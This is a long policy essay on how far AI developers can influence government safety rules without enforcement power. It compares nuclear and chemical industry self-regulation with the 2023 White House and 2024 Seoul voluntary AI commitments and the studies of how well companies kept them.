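# Influence without enforcement: what AI developers can and cannot achieve by advising governments on safety

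## Influence, enforcement and the arrangements between them

*Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also help make the rules for those models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the best known. These companies answer official requests for comment, send staff to the committees that write technical standards, give government testers access to their models and publish promises about their own conduct. Some of them, Anthropic most prominently, say that reducing serious risk from AI is part of their purpose. Here, *safety-focused developer* means a company with that stated aim, whatever its conduct.

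Officials often want developers' help. Many developers have an *advisory relationship* with at least one government, meaning a standing arrangement in which the company informs or counsels officials who remain free to ignore it. A regulator may trust a company and take its briefings at every stage of drafting a rule, but the company still cannot enforce the rule or keep it in place. It cannot fine a competitor that skips a safety test, and if a new administration drops the test, the company can do little more than object.

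*Influence* is a change in what a government does that would not have happened without the company's action. *Enforcement* is the legal power to detect and penalize breaches of a rule. Without enforcement, a rule may change nothing. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes, 1998), a survey of environmental enforcement, starts from the point that rules are useful only to the extent that firms comply with them.

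A developer has access when officials hear its views, as when an agency cites its comment in the explanation published with a new rule, but access does not guarantee influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis by Love of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that a record of having listened helps a rule survive in court.

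A developer has influence once its advice changes the outcome. For example, it might show that nobody can run a proposed test on a model of a certain size, and the agency might then rewrite the test. Small changes like this are the easiest to get. According to *When Will They Listen?*, a study of US rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change substance succeeded significantly less often. Control means deciding the outcome, and it belongs to the official who signs the rule or the legislature that passes it. A developer can decline to release its own model whatever an agency thinks, but its control doesn't extend beyond its own products.

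Influence is hard to prove because nobody can observe the rule the government would have written without the company's advice. A final text that matches the company's wishes may show only that officials already agreed with it.

### From advice to licence

Governments and developers deal with one another through a range of instruments, which run roughly from weak to strong.

| Instrument | What it consists of | Who can penalise a breach |
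|---|---|---|
| Advice | Comments, briefings, draft text | Nobody; there is no duty to breach |
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise with no legal penalty written into it | Nobody under the promise itself; customers, staff and the press can make a breach costly |
| Testing agreement | Access to a model for outside examiners | Usually nobody; either side can walk away, and the tester may be free to publish |
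| Technical standard | A written method that an expert committee has agreed | An auditor who withholds a certificate, or a buyer who requires one |
| Contract | Terms between named parties | The other party, by suing or ending the deal |
| Statute | Duties on everyone within its scope | The agency, prosecutor or private plaintiff that the law empowers, usually through the courts |
| Licence | Permission that a company needs before it may act | The licensing authority, by suspending or revoking it |

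The most important AI testing agreements cover *pre-deployment testing*, in which a government body or other outsider examines a model before its release. In the United States, the main official tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

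The order in the table is approximate. A voluntary commitment can acquire some legal force because US consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims, and a broken public promise may count as one. A standard becomes binding once a statute or a contract requires it. A statute with no inspectors to enforce it may influence a company less than a large customer does. US state laws have a further weakness, because Congress can override them with federal law (*federal preemption*).

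A contract is the only instrument on the list that the developer can enforce itself. A company that sells to a government can write limits on use into the deal and stop supplying if the customer breaks them. Such limits were at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But a contract binds only its signatories, so the government can buy from a rival that never accepted the same terms.

### Why governments listen

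The most obvious reason AI developers can influence governments is that they know things officials do not. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel writes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private employers pay more, and that some new risks may be visible only to people working close to frontier development. A developer can explain how a model behaves, what a test would cost and which clause in a draft makes no technical sense.

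Companies' choice of whom to help depends on more than expertise. Political scientists had long noticed that lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if their job is to change minds or buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists increase these legislators' capacity to act on their existing opinions. A legislator cares about many issues but has little time and few staff. A lobbyist specialises in one issue and provides free policy analysis, political intelligence (who will vote how, and which procedure will work) and labour.

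Hall and Deardorff compare a legislator's limited effort to a household budget, divided between the lobbyist's issue and everything else. If the lobbyist provides material for a speech the legislator had already decided to give, much of the time saved may go to other causes. They think lobbying is more like a matching grant, in which the lobbyist's help grows with the effort the legislator's office puts in. For example, the lobbyist brings an idea for an amendment, and the legislator tells an assistant to drop other work and develop it. Effort then shifts towards the shared issue and away from something lower on the legislator's list.

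On this account, influence does not require persuasion. Hall and Deardorff quote an earlier scholar, Wright, who held that access becomes influence when legislators adjust their beliefs. A subsidy can change what a legislature does without changing legislators' beliefs, because it can get a bill written that would otherwise have been dropped for lack of staff time.

The same account implies that this kind of help is of little use to opponents, and that lobbyists seldom offer it to the uncommitted. The theory concerns members of the US Congress, but short-staffed agencies seem likely to respond similarly. If so, an AI developer's technical help should have a large effect on a government that already wants to test models and very little on one that has decided testing is a burden.

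### Why companies keep promises

Companies sometimes keep voluntary promises, and one explanation is the *threat of regulation*, the prospect that lawmakers will impose binding rules if they don't. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied industry self-regulation in European environmental policy and asked whether it needs such a threat to emerge and work. The "shadow of hierarchy" is the government's power to legislate. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, had earlier built an economic model on the same idea. In their model, firms and regulators both have a reason to reach a voluntary agreement, since it can give firms more flexibility and save the regulator administrative costs.

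Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) reached a related conclusion by watching inspectors at work. *Responsive Regulation* describes an enforcement pyramid. At the wide base, where most regulation happens, the inspector tries persuasion. If that fails, the regulator moves up through a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, and a temporary shutdown or suspension of the licence, to permanent loss of the licence at the tip. Persuasion works better when the firm knows that the other steps exist. A single drastic sanction works less well, because a regulator that can only punish a television station by taking it off the air will almost never do so, and the station knows this.

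Outside inspectors can give more influence to people inside a firm who already want to do the right thing. Braithwaite sat in on nursing-home inspections, where staff regularly tipped off the inspectors about problems that management had not addressed. One administrator said of the inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." A safety team at an AI company could be in a similar position, and its arguments might persuade management more when an outside body can act on them.

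These ideas fit into one condition. A company that looks only at its own costs will keep a promise if

**C < (p × F) + R + (q × L)**

Here C is the cost of compliance, p the chance somebody detects a breach, F the penalty, R the loss of reputation the company expects from a breach, q the amount by which a breach raises the chance of a new law, and L what that law would cost the company.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer has promised to hold back each new model for outside testing, and the delay costs it $20 million a year. Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty, so p × F is zero however good the detection is. The company expects a breach to cost it $8 million in reputation. It also thinks a breach would raise the chance of a strict licensing law by five percentage points. The law would cost it $400 million, so this adds an expected $20 million. Breaking the promise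 therefore costs $28 million and keeping it costs $20 million, so the company keeps it.

If the threat of a law falls to zero, perhaps because an election has changed the legislature, the same breach costs the company only $8 million, while dropping the tests saves it $12 million a year. Its managers may be as sincere as before. To make the breach unprofitable again by statute, lawmakers would need a fine of more than $24 million if the chance of detection were even, or more than $120 million if only one breach in ten were caught.

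The condition depends on how much a breach changes the chance of a law. A company has no more reason to keep a promise when a law is certain to pass regardless than when it will never pass. A threat to a whole industry also creates what Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, identify as a free-rider problem, in which each firm can hope that the others will behave well enough to prevent the law. If one developer's breach changed the chance of a law by half a percentage point instead of five, the threat in the example would be worth $2 million, and the promise would fail.

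The record outside AI is mixed. Meyer examined self-regulation in European intermodal transport, where freight changes between road, rail and ship. The European Commission's threat to legislate was very credible, and public bodies had fairly high control over the private process, yet the threat did not have the predicted effect. Evidently, a credible threat does not guarantee a working agreement. The condition also leaves out conviction, since some managers will pay for safety because they believe in it. But C includes the ground a company loses to rivals while it waits, so a company gives up more by acting on that belief as competition increases.

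### The capture objection

Many critics think the company's influence on government is already too strong, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as a help that may be too weak. *Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names the features that make AI prone to capture, including rapid change, concentrated resources and an industry that knows far more than its overseers. Policymakers who recognise that they lack expertise seek it from dominant companies that have a stake in the answer.

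*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides the fullest interview evidence. It draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, and the researchers approached nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. Experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering what officials regard as the problem and the plausible remedies, in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Most feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed the use of rules against competitors. One expert complained that companies' voluntary commitments in effect set the agenda for regulation. On this view, a safety promise can do harm even when the company keeps it, if it persuades lawmakers to settle for what the company was already doing.

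In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles published around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and around three international AI summits. The most common included the argument that regulation stifles innovation, and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. They also describe lobbying, former policymakers taking jobs with the companies, and retaliation against whistleblowers. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of his theory, Braithwaite argues that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless some third party takes part alongside the state and business.

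This evidence is stronger on attempts at influence than on results. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a policy outcome against the public interest, and most of their interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had reached that point. Their interviews are also nearly three years old. A count of instances in news articles shows how widespread the tactics are, but not which laws they changed. Tran and colleagues looked for one form of capture, in which firms swamp regulators with technical information, in 2,664 comments on US AI policy and found little sign of it. At equal length, comments from universities, civil-society groups, governments and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. This finding covers only written comments, and companies have larger advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional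 testimony.

Defenders of industry involvement reply that regulators without industry knowledge write bad rules, such as requiring tests that measure the wrong thing and so burden honest companies without protecting anyone. Wei and colleagues accept much of this and call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable", particularly where it gives regulators technical expertise and a view inside the companies. But companies also use the advice they give to promote their own interests. One of the researchers' interviewees, who had worked in Congress, recalled witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange who mixed real expertise on cybercrime with points that suited their employer.

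The motives of a safety-focused developer are especially hard to judge from outside. R Street, a US think tank, explains regulatory capture partly through the economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers for profit. A developer that asks for strict safety rules may have both motives at once. It is easier to establish what the developer asked for and what followed.

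Four questions therefore apply to each case, from the older industries that policed themselves to the White House accord of September 2026. What did the company want? What did it get, counting changed decisions rather than meetings? Who could penalise a breach by the company, a rival or the government? What happened when the government wanted something different from the company? The fourth question is the most revealing, because an arrangement without enforcement can look the same as a strongly enforced one while both sides want the same thing.

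## Two older industries that policed themselves: nuclear power and chemicals

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Five years later, a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. After each accident, American companies in that industry set up a scheme to police themselves. Most researchers regard the nuclear scheme as a success, but the best-known study of the chemical scheme found no benefit in its early years.

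### Inspection by colleagues

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, alongside those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Two months later, in December 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes them as bound together because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since.

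The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It found that INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. Each inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. Inspectors watched people do their jobs, including crews handling simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to do only what was on a list.

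INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. At a yearly conference, its president privately told the chief executives of all 26 utilities every site's grade. About 40 percent of the grades were 1s, and 10 to 15 percent were 3s or 4s. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The public never saw the grades. INPO says in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that it keeps its reports private because plant staff would not otherwise speak frankly.

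A bad grade can also cost a company money through its insurance. A company must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the nuclear companies own together, and INPO's findings affect the premium (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). INPO can suspend a member that ignores it, which could put the member's insurance at risk. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and has not reported it, INPO has promised to make sure the NRC finds out. The NRC can close a plant or revoke its licence.

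### Peach Bottom

The nuclear plant at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, shows how much peer pressure achieved without the regulator. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner. An executive at the company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline and told the company's two top executives. The inspectors returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and put the plant in the lowest category, 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Management was defensive at the next meeting, so INPO sent a special letter. In April 1986 Pate met the two executives privately after operators mishandled the reactor's control rods. The plant kept running, and by the autumn inspection it had improved slightly, to a 4.

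The NRC was also trying persuasion. In June 1986 it criticised sloppy work, complacency and defensive management. Its executive director wrote to the chief executive, and in November he and the NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately.

Late in 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to management without result, then went to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators had slept on shift. The agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). In the company's internal investigation, witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion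 when everybody in the control room was asleep.

Private warnings from both INPO and the NRC had therefore failed for 27 months. The NRC had the power to close the plant throughout that time, but management changed course only after the agency used that power. Insurance did not make the difference either, although in November 1984, before the first of these bad inspections, the company had authorised INPO to send its reports to the insurer NEIL.

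INPO had more effect once the plant was shut. The company at first blamed the operators, and in September 1987 it told the NRC's commissioners that the problems were mainly at the plant. Pate had already told a committee of the board that the real problem was at headquarters. INPO graded the plant 5 again that autumn. When its team presented the findings, the chief executive asked why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In January 1988 Pate asked the company to give his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the leaders of the NRC. The NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988) records that on March 7 the company named a new president and said that the chief executive would retire after the annual meeting in April.

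Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO brought about the two top executives' removal by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The 1988 correspondence shows INPO acting more openly, asking the company to hand over the letter, which the company did. Either way, the company didn't announce the chief executive's departure until March 1988, more than eleven months after the shutdown. The episode can't show how often private pressure works, because there would be little public record of a plant that improved after a bad grade.

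Some critics thought the NRC relied on the industry too much. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself." The country has had no accident like Three Mile Island since, which counts against the most alarming forecasts of the time, but the concern has returned. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC plans fewer plant inspections and that its chair defends this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Several new reactor companies are also reluctant to join INPO, and only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

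### Responsible Care

Chemical companies also shared a reputation, because most people did not distinguish one from another. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Canadian producers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in October 1989 as a condition of membership.

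Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". An Australian study, Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in the programme, because each company could leave the effort to others.

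King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions, and followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because members were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

Adding up pounds of emissions would treat a mild solvent like a poison, so the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They divided the amount of each chemical by its reportable quantity, the size of accidental spill at which a company must alert the authorities:

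**E = Σ (pounds of chemical released ÷ reportable quantity of that chemical)**

One pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, whose threshold is 5,000 pounds. King and Lenox then estimated how much a facility with a given number of employees would be expected to emit in each line of business and each year. A facility's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions. They averaged these scores for each firm, giving larger facilities more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

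Firms that polluted more than others of their size and sector were more likely to be members. In the main models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter version that removed constant differences between firms or between facilities, members still improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. This version is a weak test because it can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

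Members of the programme improved no faster after 1990 than before. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and the rate of improvement rose after 1990, but the rise came from non-members. A simple before-and-after comparison of the industry would have missed this difference and made the programme look good. One possible explanation for the non-members' faster improvement is that the programme turned critics' attention to them.

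The study has weaknesses. Its models explain only a small part of the variation in improvement. Members may have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. Emissions data also don't measure worker safety or preparation for accidents. The oil spill commission gave Responsible Care more credit and attributed its success to executives who pressed laggards at industry meetings. King and Lenox looked for the results of such pressure in the emissions data and found none.

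The association later tightened the scheme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied to the research by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now had third-party verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his work with Lenox with helping the programme "achieve its promise". This credit doesn't establish how much outside certification reduced pollution, and the 2000 study can't either, because its data end in 1996. King concludes more broadly that successful schemes tend to combine impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties, with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

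### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

In both industries, companies expected an accident at one to hurt them all, so this shared fate can't explain why one scheme did better. Shared fate gives companies a reason to found a scheme, but it can also encourage them to hide problems. According to Trout, when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to emerge, other plant owners pressed for a settlement. King and Lenox make a similar point about chemicals, where a trade association can protect its members by improving public perception without reducing pollution.

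Trout expects a serious AI accident to damage every frontier developer's reputation, as Three Mile Island damaged every nuclear operator's. Developers would therefore face a free-rider problem, because each would benefit from the others' safety work even if it neglected its own. Even well-intentioned developers could cause an accident, since the more of them decide independently what is safe to release, the more likely it is that one makes a disastrous mistake. However, AI developers probably have a weaker shared interest in preventing accidents than nuclear utilities do. Regulation limited competition among the utilities, while an AI company might gain the customers that a disgraced rival loses.

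Rivalry also makes inspection harder. INPO's inspectors come from elsewhere in the nuclear industry, and INPO expects its members not to use what they learn for competitive advantage. Under the same arrangement, a frontier AI developer would have to let a competitor's engineers examine its most valuable work. The external auditors that AI companies have since promised would avoid this difficulty. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways to govern AI and rates industry self-regulation without independent certification as the weakest, but accepts that accredited laboratories or independent auditors could raise the rating. Trout sees the beginnings of an INPO in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, but thinks it has "a very long way to go".

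Insurance could provide a penalty, and insurers have begun to cover AI products, but only for small and medium accidents. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants governments to require cover for catastrophes in a form that would encourage developers to own an insurer together, as the nuclear companies do. He doubts they will do so otherwise. Developers could punish one another directly, but antitrust law often restricts penalties that competitors agree on among themselves. Without such penalties, compliance depends on reputation and the threat of a law.

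The largest difference between AI and nuclear power is that no US agency licenses frontier models, so none can suspend a developer's licence as the NRC can suspend a reactor's. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) judged that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient and listed licensing among the options, but said voluntary schemes could help build the infrastructure for formal rules. AI does have the advantage that there are few frontier developers, as there are few nuclear operators (INPO has 22 members), and a small group can more easily notice when one company stops doing its share.

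Some critics think any comparison between AI and nuclear technology is misleading. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) reports the objection that nuclear weapons have centralised control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophes, and that AI has none of these. It replies that civilian power stations are a better parallel. This answers only part of the objection, because a power station also stays in one place and fails there, whereas an AI model can run in thousands of copies.

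INPO's inspectors can also compare a plant with decades of experience at similar plants. AI safety engineering is still changing quickly, so an AI inspector may not know what good practice looks like, and a grade from 1 to 5 could suggest more certainty than anyone has. Safety also saves money more obviously at a reactor. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and 1998 MIT research found that INPO's work reduced unexpected shutdowns. An AI developer that delays a model for testing may see no such saving.

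Researchers who study domestic AI regulation are more hopeful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of their work, finds them fairly optimistic that nuclear safety methods can be applied to AI, including incident reporting and the rule that an operator must show its risks fall below a set threshold. The critics' objections mainly concern such methods and how an inspector would judge an AI developer. Nothing in those objections suggests that a developer would heed a private warning more readily than Philadelphia Electric did.

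## The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

AI developers made their first major joint promises to a government without creating a body like INPO to check that they kept them. On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that officials and executives negotiated the terms without public deliberation or authority from Congress.

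### What the companies promised

The table summarises the eight commitments. Its last column gives the signatories' average score on each one in a later compliance study, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

| Commitment | What the companies said they would do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking | 35% |
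| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Model-weight security | Protect unreleased weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from hackers and insiders | 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-made sound and images | 92% |
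| Public reporting | Publish each major new model's capabilities, limits and safety test results | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study bias, protect privacy and children, and support safety teams | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education | 35% |

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, published in July 2023, limited the commitments that mention particular models to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The promises to test and report on new models therefore covered no model that was publicly available when they were announced.

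The wording also leaves unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each later release. If it means July 2023, most leading models since then have been in scope. If it means the date of each release, a company whose best model trails the leader's has promised very little about that model. The version for the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), avoided this problem by covering any model more powerful than the best one the company had produced.

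The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", so the commitments had no end date if lawmakers passed nothing. The clause doesn't specify whose regulations count or who decides whether they cover the same issues. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that AI would require new laws and enforcement.

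### The compliance study

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats to its model weights. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed in 76 percent of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

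The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act on the commitments, so the researchers suspect that the original seven scored higher because the commitments were closer to what they were already doing.

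Model-weight security was the weakest commitment. In the study's detailed table, ten companies score zero on it and the average is 23 percent. (The abstract gives eleven zeros and 17 percent, which is what the table would show if Palantir had scored zero instead of full marks.) The score for marking AI content is high partly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. Among the eight that do make them, the average was 84 percent. Every company published its models' capabilities, which also helps promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

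A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights has little relevance to them. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

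The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design, because nobody created a way to monitor the commitments or tell the public about progress. They suggest that signatories of future commitments could publish a report after six months on what they had done and whether they had changed anything.

### The executive order and the advisory board

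In October 2023 the administration turned part of the promise to share information into a legal duty. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry, including the power to demand information. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report their training plans, their protection of the model weights and their red-teaming results to the Commerce Department. No publicly known model had reached that threshold at the time. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when the administration changed.

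The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to establish an AI Safety and Security Board. The department named 22 members in April 2024, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, along with civil-rights leaders, academics and elected officials. The board advised the department on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. In November 2024 the department published a framework developed with the board, which made non-binding recommendations to developers and infrastructure operators.

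President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. That week the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the AI board. Trump also issued Executive Order 14179, which required officials to find other measures taken under Biden's order and suspend or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy.

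The voluntary commitments survived because they didn't depend on the order. The companies' own safety policies also survived, as did the US AI Safety Institute, although its mission later changed. The legal duty and the board had depended on the president's support, and the chief executives on the board could not save either.

After the change of government, the promises may have remained in name only. The new administration had not asked for them and had little reason to care whether companies kept them, so a breach was less likely to lead to a federal law. Wang and colleagues stopped gathering evidence three weeks before the change, so their scores describe the companies' behaviour under the administration that had obtained the promises.

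### The Seoul commitments

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 organisations had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

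*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, repeats most of the White House list and goes further. Each signatory agreed to define the point at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how it would keep them below that point. If it could not, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing its models. Finally, it agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and publicly explain any later changes to its approach.

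Because this promise had a deadline and required a document, outsiders could check it more easily than most of the White House commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies by August 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Several other companies published theirs in the last days before the summit, although xAI's was only a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found just after the deadline that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

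Four more companies joined the original 16 signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 12 of the 20 had published frameworks by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The commitments gave governments no power to penalise any of them.

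Even the published frameworks contain few commitments that an outsider could hold a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The criteria are demanding for a young field, but a company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54 percent. Many companies write only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who would decide. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

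### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no *model card*, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House and in Seoul, and a code of conduct the G7 countries had agreed on. Google told them it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. It did not answer their questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

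Google's head of product for Gemini said in early April that the company had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". But days earlier, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google published a short card on April 16, which was 22 days after the release. A fuller account of the safety tests followed on April 28 and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

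On August 29, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Their open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, asked Google to treat any public release as deployment, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule and name the outside testers of each model. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by UK AISI. It also told TIME that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release.

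The charge is stronger on disclosure than on testing. The Seoul text requires a company to assess a model before deployment, but to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google's internal tests may have been enough. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of that commitment, but calls its failure to disclose whether governments had tested the model an explicit violation. The text sets no deadline for that disclosure, which gives Google some defence, but declining to answer a direct question for months weakens it.

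Other developers had similar lapses. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, and xAI had not published one for Grok 4, released in July, when the letter appeared. PauseAI's British director said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London. The campaign and the press got Google to disclose UK AISI's involvement five months after the release, but they had no power to get the safety reports published on time.

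### Compliance in 2026

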